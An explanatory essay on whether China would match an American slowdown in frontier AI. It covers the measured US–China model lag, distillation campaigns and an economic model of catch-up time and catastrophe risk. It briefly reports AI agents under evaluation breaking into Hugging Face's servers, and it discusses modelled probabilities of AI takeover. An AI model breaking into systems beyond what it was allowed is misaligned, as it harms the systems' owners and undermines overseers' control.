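# Would China and other states match an American slowdown in frontier AI?

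## The question and the argument behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the strongest models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind. In 2026 the heads of several American companies, and many of their staff, began to argue for a slowdown, meaning any deliberate cut in the pace of frontier development. They feared that the models were improving faster than the means of keeping them safe. A common objection is that China would not slow down too, and would use the time to catch up and perhaps overtake the United States.

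The question covers other states in principle, but the objection is nearly always about China. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, describes China as the only other country with a serious AI sector.

Training and running frontier models takes compute, the combined capacity of chips, data centres and electricity. The United States and its allies try to limit China's compute through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Most leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, releasing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access.

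### Kinds of slowdown

People who argue about "a slowdown" often mean different things. The mildest is paced training, in which companies keep building stronger models, but more slowly, for instance by limiting the compute they use or the share of AI research they hand over to AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argues for a slower rate of improvement and adds that "progress will still seem fast". A legal cap would make such a limit mandatory, including for companies that would never volunteer. A full pause, or moratorium, would temporarily stop the training of stronger models.

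ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separately considers a delay in release, in which companies keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer testing. Capabilities grow just as fast, so this isn't really a slowdown, but it changes what Chinese companies have available to learn from. The US government has already imposed something close to it. In June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks over weak cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because no AI safety law covered the case.

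In American politics, it matters a good deal whether Congress or the companies themselves slow AI development. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposes any moratorium from Congress but does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, also told the companies they could slow down if they wanted to, and accused them of pretending to need permission. Some may have taken this advice. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say that their companies slowed internal development in the autumn, and Altman says OpenAI lost real ground to competitors as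 a result.

If slowing the American frontier would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or the companies chose it, so the fear of China seems to be an equal objection to both. The important difference is how many companies slow down. One cautious company slowing alone would leave its American competitors at the front, but a slowdown by all the leading companies would not.

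Slowdowns can also differ in their terms. In a unilateral slowdown, a country slows down whatever others do. Under conditional restraint, it offers to slow, or continues slowing, only if its rival also restrains itself. In a negotiated slowdown, the two sides agree on limits before either acts. The objection is strongest against a unilateral slowdown, and much confusion comes from people who refute that kind and then assume they have refuted the other two.

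### What a rival could do in answer

A government that watches its rival slow down can respond in a range of ways, from matching the slowdown to speeding up. It can reciprocate, which means showing restraint that outsiders can observe and that requires some sacrifice. It can tighten its own safety rules without slowing, as China appeared to do in September 2026. The Straits Times reports that Beijing rejected any suggestion of a slowdown but updated its AI safety governance framework on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. A government can also carry on as before, or speed up by putting more money and chips into frontier models because the leader has eased off.

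A country or company exploits a rival's restraint when it keeps or raises its own pace in order to gain from that restraint. Speeding up would usually count as exploitation. Keeping the same pace is harder to judge, because a Chinese company that trains its next model on schedule may be doing what it would have done anyway.

Whether China signed an agreement and whether it exploited an American slowdown are separate questions. The first is easy to check. The second concerns pace and motive, and answering it would require comparing what Chinese companies did with what they would have done had the Americans kept going. China could sign an agreement without committing to slow down. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on AI safety, but the declaration set no limit on the pace of development. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow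 suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this kind of cooperation as running alongside China's drive to build its own standards and alliances. China could also refuse every treaty and still slow down, because its companies ran short of chips or of American models to learn from, or because its government grew nervous for its own reasons.

A refusal to sign is still some evidence that a government does not intend to match a slowdown, since one that did would normally have something to gain by saying so. China could also pull ahead simply by continuing its work, without intending to exploit anyone. Its motive therefore hardly matters to an American who worries only about the lead, but it does matter for judging whether an offer or a threat could change what China does.

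### July to November 2026

The argument was fairly theoretical until the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to help slow the industry. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk backed it within days.

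Officials responded quickly to Amodei's essay, partly with arguments they had already made. On 8 September, four days before he published it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Breitbart News event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* took his remarks to be aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which suggests that the China argument was already being used in other disputes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent stating the objection briefly: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

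On 13 September President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The same day Johnson warned on CNN that "China will overlap us", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later Johnson told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". In Chinese state media, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the American advocates and opponents of a slowdown as partners in one effort to contain China.

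Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that month, and the two governments afterwards announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. On 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the United States would propose an emergency version of the mechanism. Little seems to have come of this yet, and the status of both arrangements is unclear. According to The Free Press Journal, Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, set out principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors.

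### The objection as five premises

The officials' remarks are slogans, as political remarks tend to be, and they leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. China, or some other rival, is close enough behind to take the lead.
2. It could go on advancing without American progress to draw on.
3. It wants to race.
4. American restraint would not change that.
5. No workable terms could make restraint mutual.

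Therefore the United States should not slow frontier AI.

Johnson's "overlap" rests on the first two premises, and Bessent's "China won't pause" on the third and fourth. Neither man states the fifth. Johnson's comment to reporters that the two countries "need to, you know, keep tabs and make commitments to one another" is in some tension with it, although he rejected any transnational agency. Removing the premises one at a time shows how much the conclusion depends on each.

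If China is years behind, the United States can slow for a long while and stay ahead. An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies have improved their models partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If most of their progress comes that way, a slower American frontier means a slower Chinese one, and *America First* concludes, while admitting that this is speculation, that American companies might slow the whole field without a treaty. Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that "the Chinese models, they distill from the US models" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*), and called distillation a polite word for stealing. This need not contradict his fear that China would race past a leader who had stopped, since a company that copies today may still be able to carry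 on alone, only more slowly. But the more of China's progress he attributes to copying, the less reason he has for that fear.

The third premise depends on what "race" means. On a strong reading, China's government is trying to build the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate. A weaker reading is enough for the objection: Chinese companies keep improving their models. A company that merely wants customers will do that, and if the first two premises are true, it will eventually pass an American frontier that has stopped moving. The strong reading matters mainly for the next two premises, because a state that races out of fear of falling behind is a much better candidate for a deal than one that wants to dominate.

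Bessent's fourth premise is a forecast of how China would respond to an American slowdown, which no American government has yet tried, but he states it as a fact about China's character. If China is hurrying partly because America is, an American slowdown would remove some of its reason to hurry.

The first four premises, if true, show only that the United States should not slow down alone. It could still offer to slow down if others do, with each side checking the other. Someone who believes the first four premises but doubts the fifth therefore has a reason to bargain. Amodei is partly in this position. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down. He wants tighter chip controls in the meantime, but the last step of his plan is coordination with governments, including China's.

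The objection holds only if all five premises are true. If someone gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent, all five would be true only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The figure should be higher, because a China bent on dominance makes the third, fourth and fifth premises all more likely. Defenders of the objection can also fairly reply that one chance in three is plenty when the loss is as bad as Bessent describes. But appeals to the stakes don't settle the matter, because those who want a slowdown can point to large losses too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warns that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

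### How long a slowdown, against how long a lead

Even if all five premises hold, the objection is weaker when the slowdown is short compared with the lead. If the follower needs seven months to reach a leader that has stopped, the leader is still a month ahead after a six-month pause. Seven months is about the average gap that the research group Epoch AI finds between Chinese and American models, according to ChinaTalk. If the leader instead slows to half speed, the follower gains half a month each month and catches up after fourteen months.

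If the follower keeps its old pace, the leader can slow down by a total of seven months before losing first place, however it spreads out the delay. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety work longer than that, "an extra year or two". He accepts in his essay that China's projects will pull ahead if the democracies slow by more than their lead. To gain a year or two without falling behind, the United States would need a larger lead, an agreement, or China to slow down too.

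80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks, who put the gap at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts". On that view, a three-month slowdown does harm even if China never gets in front, because a narrower lead gives the United States less time to prepare for whatever China builds next. This objection is more modest than the fear of being overtaken, and it needs weighing against the benefits of those three months.

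In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes talking to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown. She asked them how much lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies on offer that the working answer was "the larger, the better". By that standard, no lead would ever be large enough to use on a slowdown, however short.

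## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The first premise is that China is close enough behind to take the lead. Many Americans began to believe this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had launched the first such models four months earlier. R1 was more cost-effective than similar American models and upset stock markets around the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow a new American method within months, despite export controls.

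DeepSeek's R1 still trailed the best American models after an update in May 2025. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The updated R1 scored 142.2. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 the previous December, and by May OpenAI was selling o3, which scored 147. Later that year CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security and even cost.

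People also made little use of R1 in paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one" did anything economically valuable with it, which must be an exaggeration. But they think the newer Chinese models can handle many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns money from. Qian argues that much of Washington is still reacting to the DeepSeek shock. People there see that China is months behind on every general benchmark but suspect that the benchmarks have missed something.

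The rankings have swung a good deal since then. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth. Rankings exaggerate such swings, because a few American releases in one month can push a model down six places even if it is only slightly weaker than all of them. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

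### The lag in months

The lag is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the Chinese model is now. To measure it, a tester scores the Chinese model and looks up when the best American model first reached that score.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Those data end around December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI has a figure for open-weight models, which is a close proxy because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May. An earlier edition of this comparison put the gap at three months.

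CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. That probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. Fitting all the results at once puts every model on one scale, even if some models weren't tested on every task. CAISI then draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measures the time between them.

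CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about fourteen times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about four times in ten.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) matches models more directly, by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a Chinese one. It has published these comparisons only for cyber skills (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks that they had to break into step by step.

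The table gives the lag for particular Chinese models, with the American level that each one matched.

| Tester | Chinese model | American level matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025), overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), cyber | 4 months |
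| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), simulated networks | under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, short cyber tasks | 5 months |

UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the main simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never led the field in cyber skills, so DeepSeek's lag on that network must be longer than seven months.

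The narrowing may not have lasted. GLM-5.2 came from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, which released GLM-5.3 in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February 2026, about the level UK AISI had found for GLM-5.2 two months before. The two groups use different tests, so the comparison is loose. But UK AISI had warned that its result did not show whether Chinese companies could repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April, and it seems they had not done so by August.

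People who survey the whole field estimate a similar or wider gap. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April that China's top models lag "by several months or more". He saw a clear American lead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks that models carry out alone. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the lag at three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026).

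### The same gap as a percentage

News reports often express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 9% in May. They compared scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's model had 83.4. Six or seven weeks later, the Artificial Analysis scores were 47 against 65, a gap of 28%. A few new releases in between can't account for a ninefold difference.

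Two models from April 2026 show how a small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days later. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi scored 151.6, which is 2.9% below Claude's 156.2 and close to Stanford's figure. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, with 153.5.

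Both the percentage and the gap in months are correct, but only the months mean much. Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero, so subtracting 100 from every score would change nothing real, yet it would put Kimi 8% behind Claude. On the original scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, is only 19% behind Claude Opus 4.7, though hardly anyone would call it 81% as good. Converting points into months requires an estimate of how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI estimates that it has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 4.6 points worth about four months. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI also puts the average open-weight gap for early 2026 at eight points, which is nearly seven months at that rate, rather than the four it reports. The two methods can disagree over short periods because new models arrive in jumps.

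Percentage scores are also misleading when a test is too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on SMT 2025, a set of high-school competition problems. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Averaging over many nearly solved tests makes any two good models look similar.

### Tests the developers have seen

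DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that the same model was eight months behind American models. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented its scores. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results.

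CAISI also included held-out tests, which the public cannot see. Questions in public benchmarks often end up in training data, so a model may partly remember the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%.

Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Z.ai said when it released GLM-5.3 that the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. That claim is hard to reconcile with Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag.

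Kimi K3 could be near the frontier in some fields and far behind in hacking. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for it, not all of them about hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted Kimi ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi took full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. It did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on every measure.

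Held-out tests have drawbacks too. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is a fair test of programming, and CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer. In CAISI's favour, UK AISI also found lags of several months using its own tests, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were better for China than its results for DeepSeek two months earlier.

### Budgets and best efforts

A model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of words, that a model can read and write. CAISI allowed a million tokens per task on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of the cap. Developers have an incentive to allow more tokens when they present a new model's results.

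A token limit could hide some of what a Chinese model can do, but the evidence suggests the effect is small. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used more tasks, the Chinese models still matched the same American models as before. UK AISI did think its setup slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Such effort can help. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

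Capping a test's budget in dollars would favour Chinese models much more than capping it in tokens. A full run of UK AISI's network attack test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek could make about seventy attempts for the same money. Someone who wants to automate a large amount of routine work might therefore find the two nearly equal in value. But the best result a model can reach matters more than its price in judging who could take the lead.

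CAISI's choice of model versions also affects the gap it measured. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse dangerous tasks, but the versions customers get block some of those tasks. A hacker choosing between a Chinese model and the public version of an American one would find a smaller gap than CAISI did.

### Models that stay in the lab

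Every lag in the table is measured from a release date or a public announcement, but American companies have begun to hold back their strongest models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to partners in critical industries, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek compared only publicly released models, so it could not have included any lead that Mythos Preview gave the United States.

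CAISI did include Mythos Preview in its GLM-5.2 report, which gives some idea of what the earlier comparison missed. On a benchmark for writing exploits for Chrome's code engine, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%, so leaving Mythos out would have cut the American lead on that test almost in half. It would have made little difference on the other tests. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling in the same month that Mythos Preview appeared, was nearly as good at PortBench and better at a set of hacking puzzles. Leaving Mythos out would probably have understated the American lead by weeks in most fields, and by more in exploit writing.

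That may not hold for other models. Companies use new models internally before they announce them, and outsiders rarely learn for how long. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well. If American companies keep building models but delay releasing them, the measured lag will shrink even though the real one has not.

### A defensible range

Overall measurements from 2026 put released Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. The low figure is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, and the high one is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six months is a fair single figure. Claims of less than three months rely on percentages or on tests that the developer picked. A lag of a year or more would require unreleased American models to be far better than the ones on sale. Outsiders can't rule that out, but they have little evidence for it. Sacks's "six to nine months"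 is a little high but reasonable.

The estimated lag is uncertain even for a single model. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of Claude Opus 4.7. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about nine months of progress. Errors in the two models' scores may partly cancel, since both were scored on many of the same tests, but a claim that the lag has moved from six months to five deserves little weight.

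It is also unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since the summer. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence saw it shrinking, but on a benchmark where the top models score close together. The Artificial Analysis scores from November suggest it is growing, but the company had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on the added tests. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could reach nine months as American companies guard their models against copying and chips become harder to rent. None of the lags in the table covers Claude Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading models of late November.

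## How long a lead lasts once the leader stops

Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, but China might need more than six months to catch up if American companies stopped. Its catch-up time depends on how much of its progress comes from diffusion, which means drawing on the leader's work. Diffusion fades once the leader stops, so the more China relies on it, the longer the catch-up time.

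### How American work reaches Chinese companies

American researchers publish some of what they learn. A Google team described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public 2017 paper. Companies have since become more secretive, but even when they explain little about a launch, competitors learn that a method works, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's first reasoning models. Researchers who move from American employers to Chinese ones take their knowledge with them. American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, gave Chinese developers complete systems to study and modify, though this must matter less now that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these channels helps Chinese developers.

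There is much more evidence about distillation, because American companies can see it in their own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

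The US government took up the accusation in April, when the White House's Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot instead credits changes to the model's architecture.

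In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

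China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. But in Xinhua's account, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry spent more effort defending distillation than denying that Chinese companies do it. It called the technique neutral and common, claimed that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

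The logs are good evidence that distillation happened, but poor evidence of how much it achieved. Billions of tokens is little compared with the trillions used in pretraining, the long first stage that gives a large model its basic abilities. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. That stage matters a lot for coding and long tasks, so the gain could still be large. In 2025, Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that someone could develop a statistical test for copying, since a distilled model picks up its teacher's mannerisms. Such a test would show whether a company had copied, but not how far behind it would have been without copying.

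American models can also help Chinese companies without any training on their outputs. Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that Chinese developers use American models as tools in their own AI research. Theft is another possible route. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI progress, warns in its proposals *How to pace the US frontier* that American companies' security could not stop a determined state from stealing their models.

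### From a lead to a catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan models what happens after the leader stops. In the simplest version, each month the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount *a* and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap G, so the follower's speed is *a* + δG.

While the leader keeps moving, a follower that matches its speed stays the same distance behind. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and diffusion shrinks with it because there is less left to copy. Only the follower's own research continues at the same rate. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, the follower catches up after

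T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan compares T* with the raw lead, which is how many months the gap represents at the speed both sides were going, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

If a follower copies nothing, u = 0 and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months after the leader stops. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on copying.

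Gan then runs the formula backwards. He assumes China would need twelve months to catch up and works out how much diffusion that implies for different raw leads.

| Raw lead | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

In the six-month case, δ is about 13% a month, and the follower's own research accounts for about a fifth of its speed. The follower is still 3.5 months of progress behind three months after the halt, 1.9 behind after six months, and 0.7 behind after nine. It closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes the next six to close the rest.

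### Where the twelve months comes from

The percentages in the table follow from two numbers that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and are not themselves findings about China. One is a raw lead of four to eight months, which agrees with the lags that testers have measured. The other is a catch-up time of about a year, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project gives this estimate without a calculation, right after observing that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

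The argument is partly circular. The group guessed a long catch-up time because it believed that China depends heavily on American work, and Gan's algebra then turned that guess back into heavy dependence. Gan describes the diffusion share as "model-implied rather than directly measured". The formula is still useful because it shows what a twelve-month catch-up would imply about diffusion.

One test of the number is what it implies about Chinese research. Gan also has a fuller version of the model, in which progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. In that version, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up imply that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan notes that the leader could reach that speed with 1.7% of its compute.

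That seems low for China. Anthropic cites an estimate that if America tightened its controls, it would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector, leaving China with about 9% of the American total. In Gan's model, speed rises with the square root of compute, so China would move at about 30% of the leader's speed. In the closest case Gan reports, the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, and it catches up in 9.1 months. At 42% it takes 7.6 months, and a follower that keeps pace without copying anything takes six. The comparison is crude because it treats each country as a single developer and assumes that both use their chips equally well, but it suggests that China would take about nine months to close a six-month lead, rather than twelve.

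Some of what Gan's model leaves out would also shorten the catch-up. Gan assumes that a follower's research gets more productive as its own AI models improve. If Chinese researchers can rent a better American model, they would get some of that boost early, and they could keep using the model after its developer had stopped building new ones. Gan's follower also never reacts to the halt, whereas a real government might spend more.

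The fuller model also starts when AI systems can do all the engineering work in AI research, a point that AI may not have reached. Members of the AI Futures Project put their median dates for that between 2027 and 2030. A pause before that point would leave both countries more dependent on human researchers, and Gan's calibration doesn't cover that case.

### Slowing instead of stopping

When the leader slows down, a follower that relies on diffusion slows down too. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap G changes by ν − a − δG each month and settles at (ν − a) / δ. Here a is the follower's speed without diffusion, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

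The leader therefore keeps some lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the six-month example, the leader needs about a fifth of its old speed to do this. At half speed, the gap shrinks from six months of progress to about 2.2 months and stays there. Below a fifth, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader first reaches the end of the period that Gan models, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

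If the leader later stopped completely, a smaller lead would still give it less time before others caught up. At the 2.2-month gap, the catch-up time is under seven months, down from twelve.

In Gan's fuller model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable, and it could cut that share to a threshold of 0.86% without ever being passed. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. However, a leader near the threshold would take about 47 months to make the progress it could have made in 18, and by then the follower would have almost caught up. The threshold also depends on the doubtful estimate of Chinese research. If that research ran at 27% of the leader's full speed instead of 13%, the same formula would put the threshold at about 3.6%.

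### What a pause does to the risk

Gan uses the fuller model to estimate the chance that either country causes a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. The estimate is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and moves its research compute into safety work, and 27% if both pause for twelve months.

The two pauses leave similar levels of risk because the follower starts behind and spends most of the year building systems less capable than the leader's. Most of the benefit comes from the leader's extra safety research. If the leader used its compute to serve customers instead during the pause, the risk would still be 71%. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7%.

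These probabilities depend on inputs at least as uncertain as the catch-up time. The AI Futures Project gave its figures, a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and 40% under strict regulation, "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that once one country finishes, it can end the danger from both, for instance by intervening against the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% if both race and 94% with a unilateral pause, so pausing alone reduces the risk very little. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a race carries only a 28% risk to begin with.

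Gan also finds that some domestic rules make the world less safe when the follower keeps racing. One rule caps the estimated risk that a company may run each month, so the company has to slow down when it reaches the cap. Another lets companies use only older models to do AI research. The leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65% under the cap and to 68% under the older-model rule, but global risk rises from 80% to 97% and 87%, respectively.

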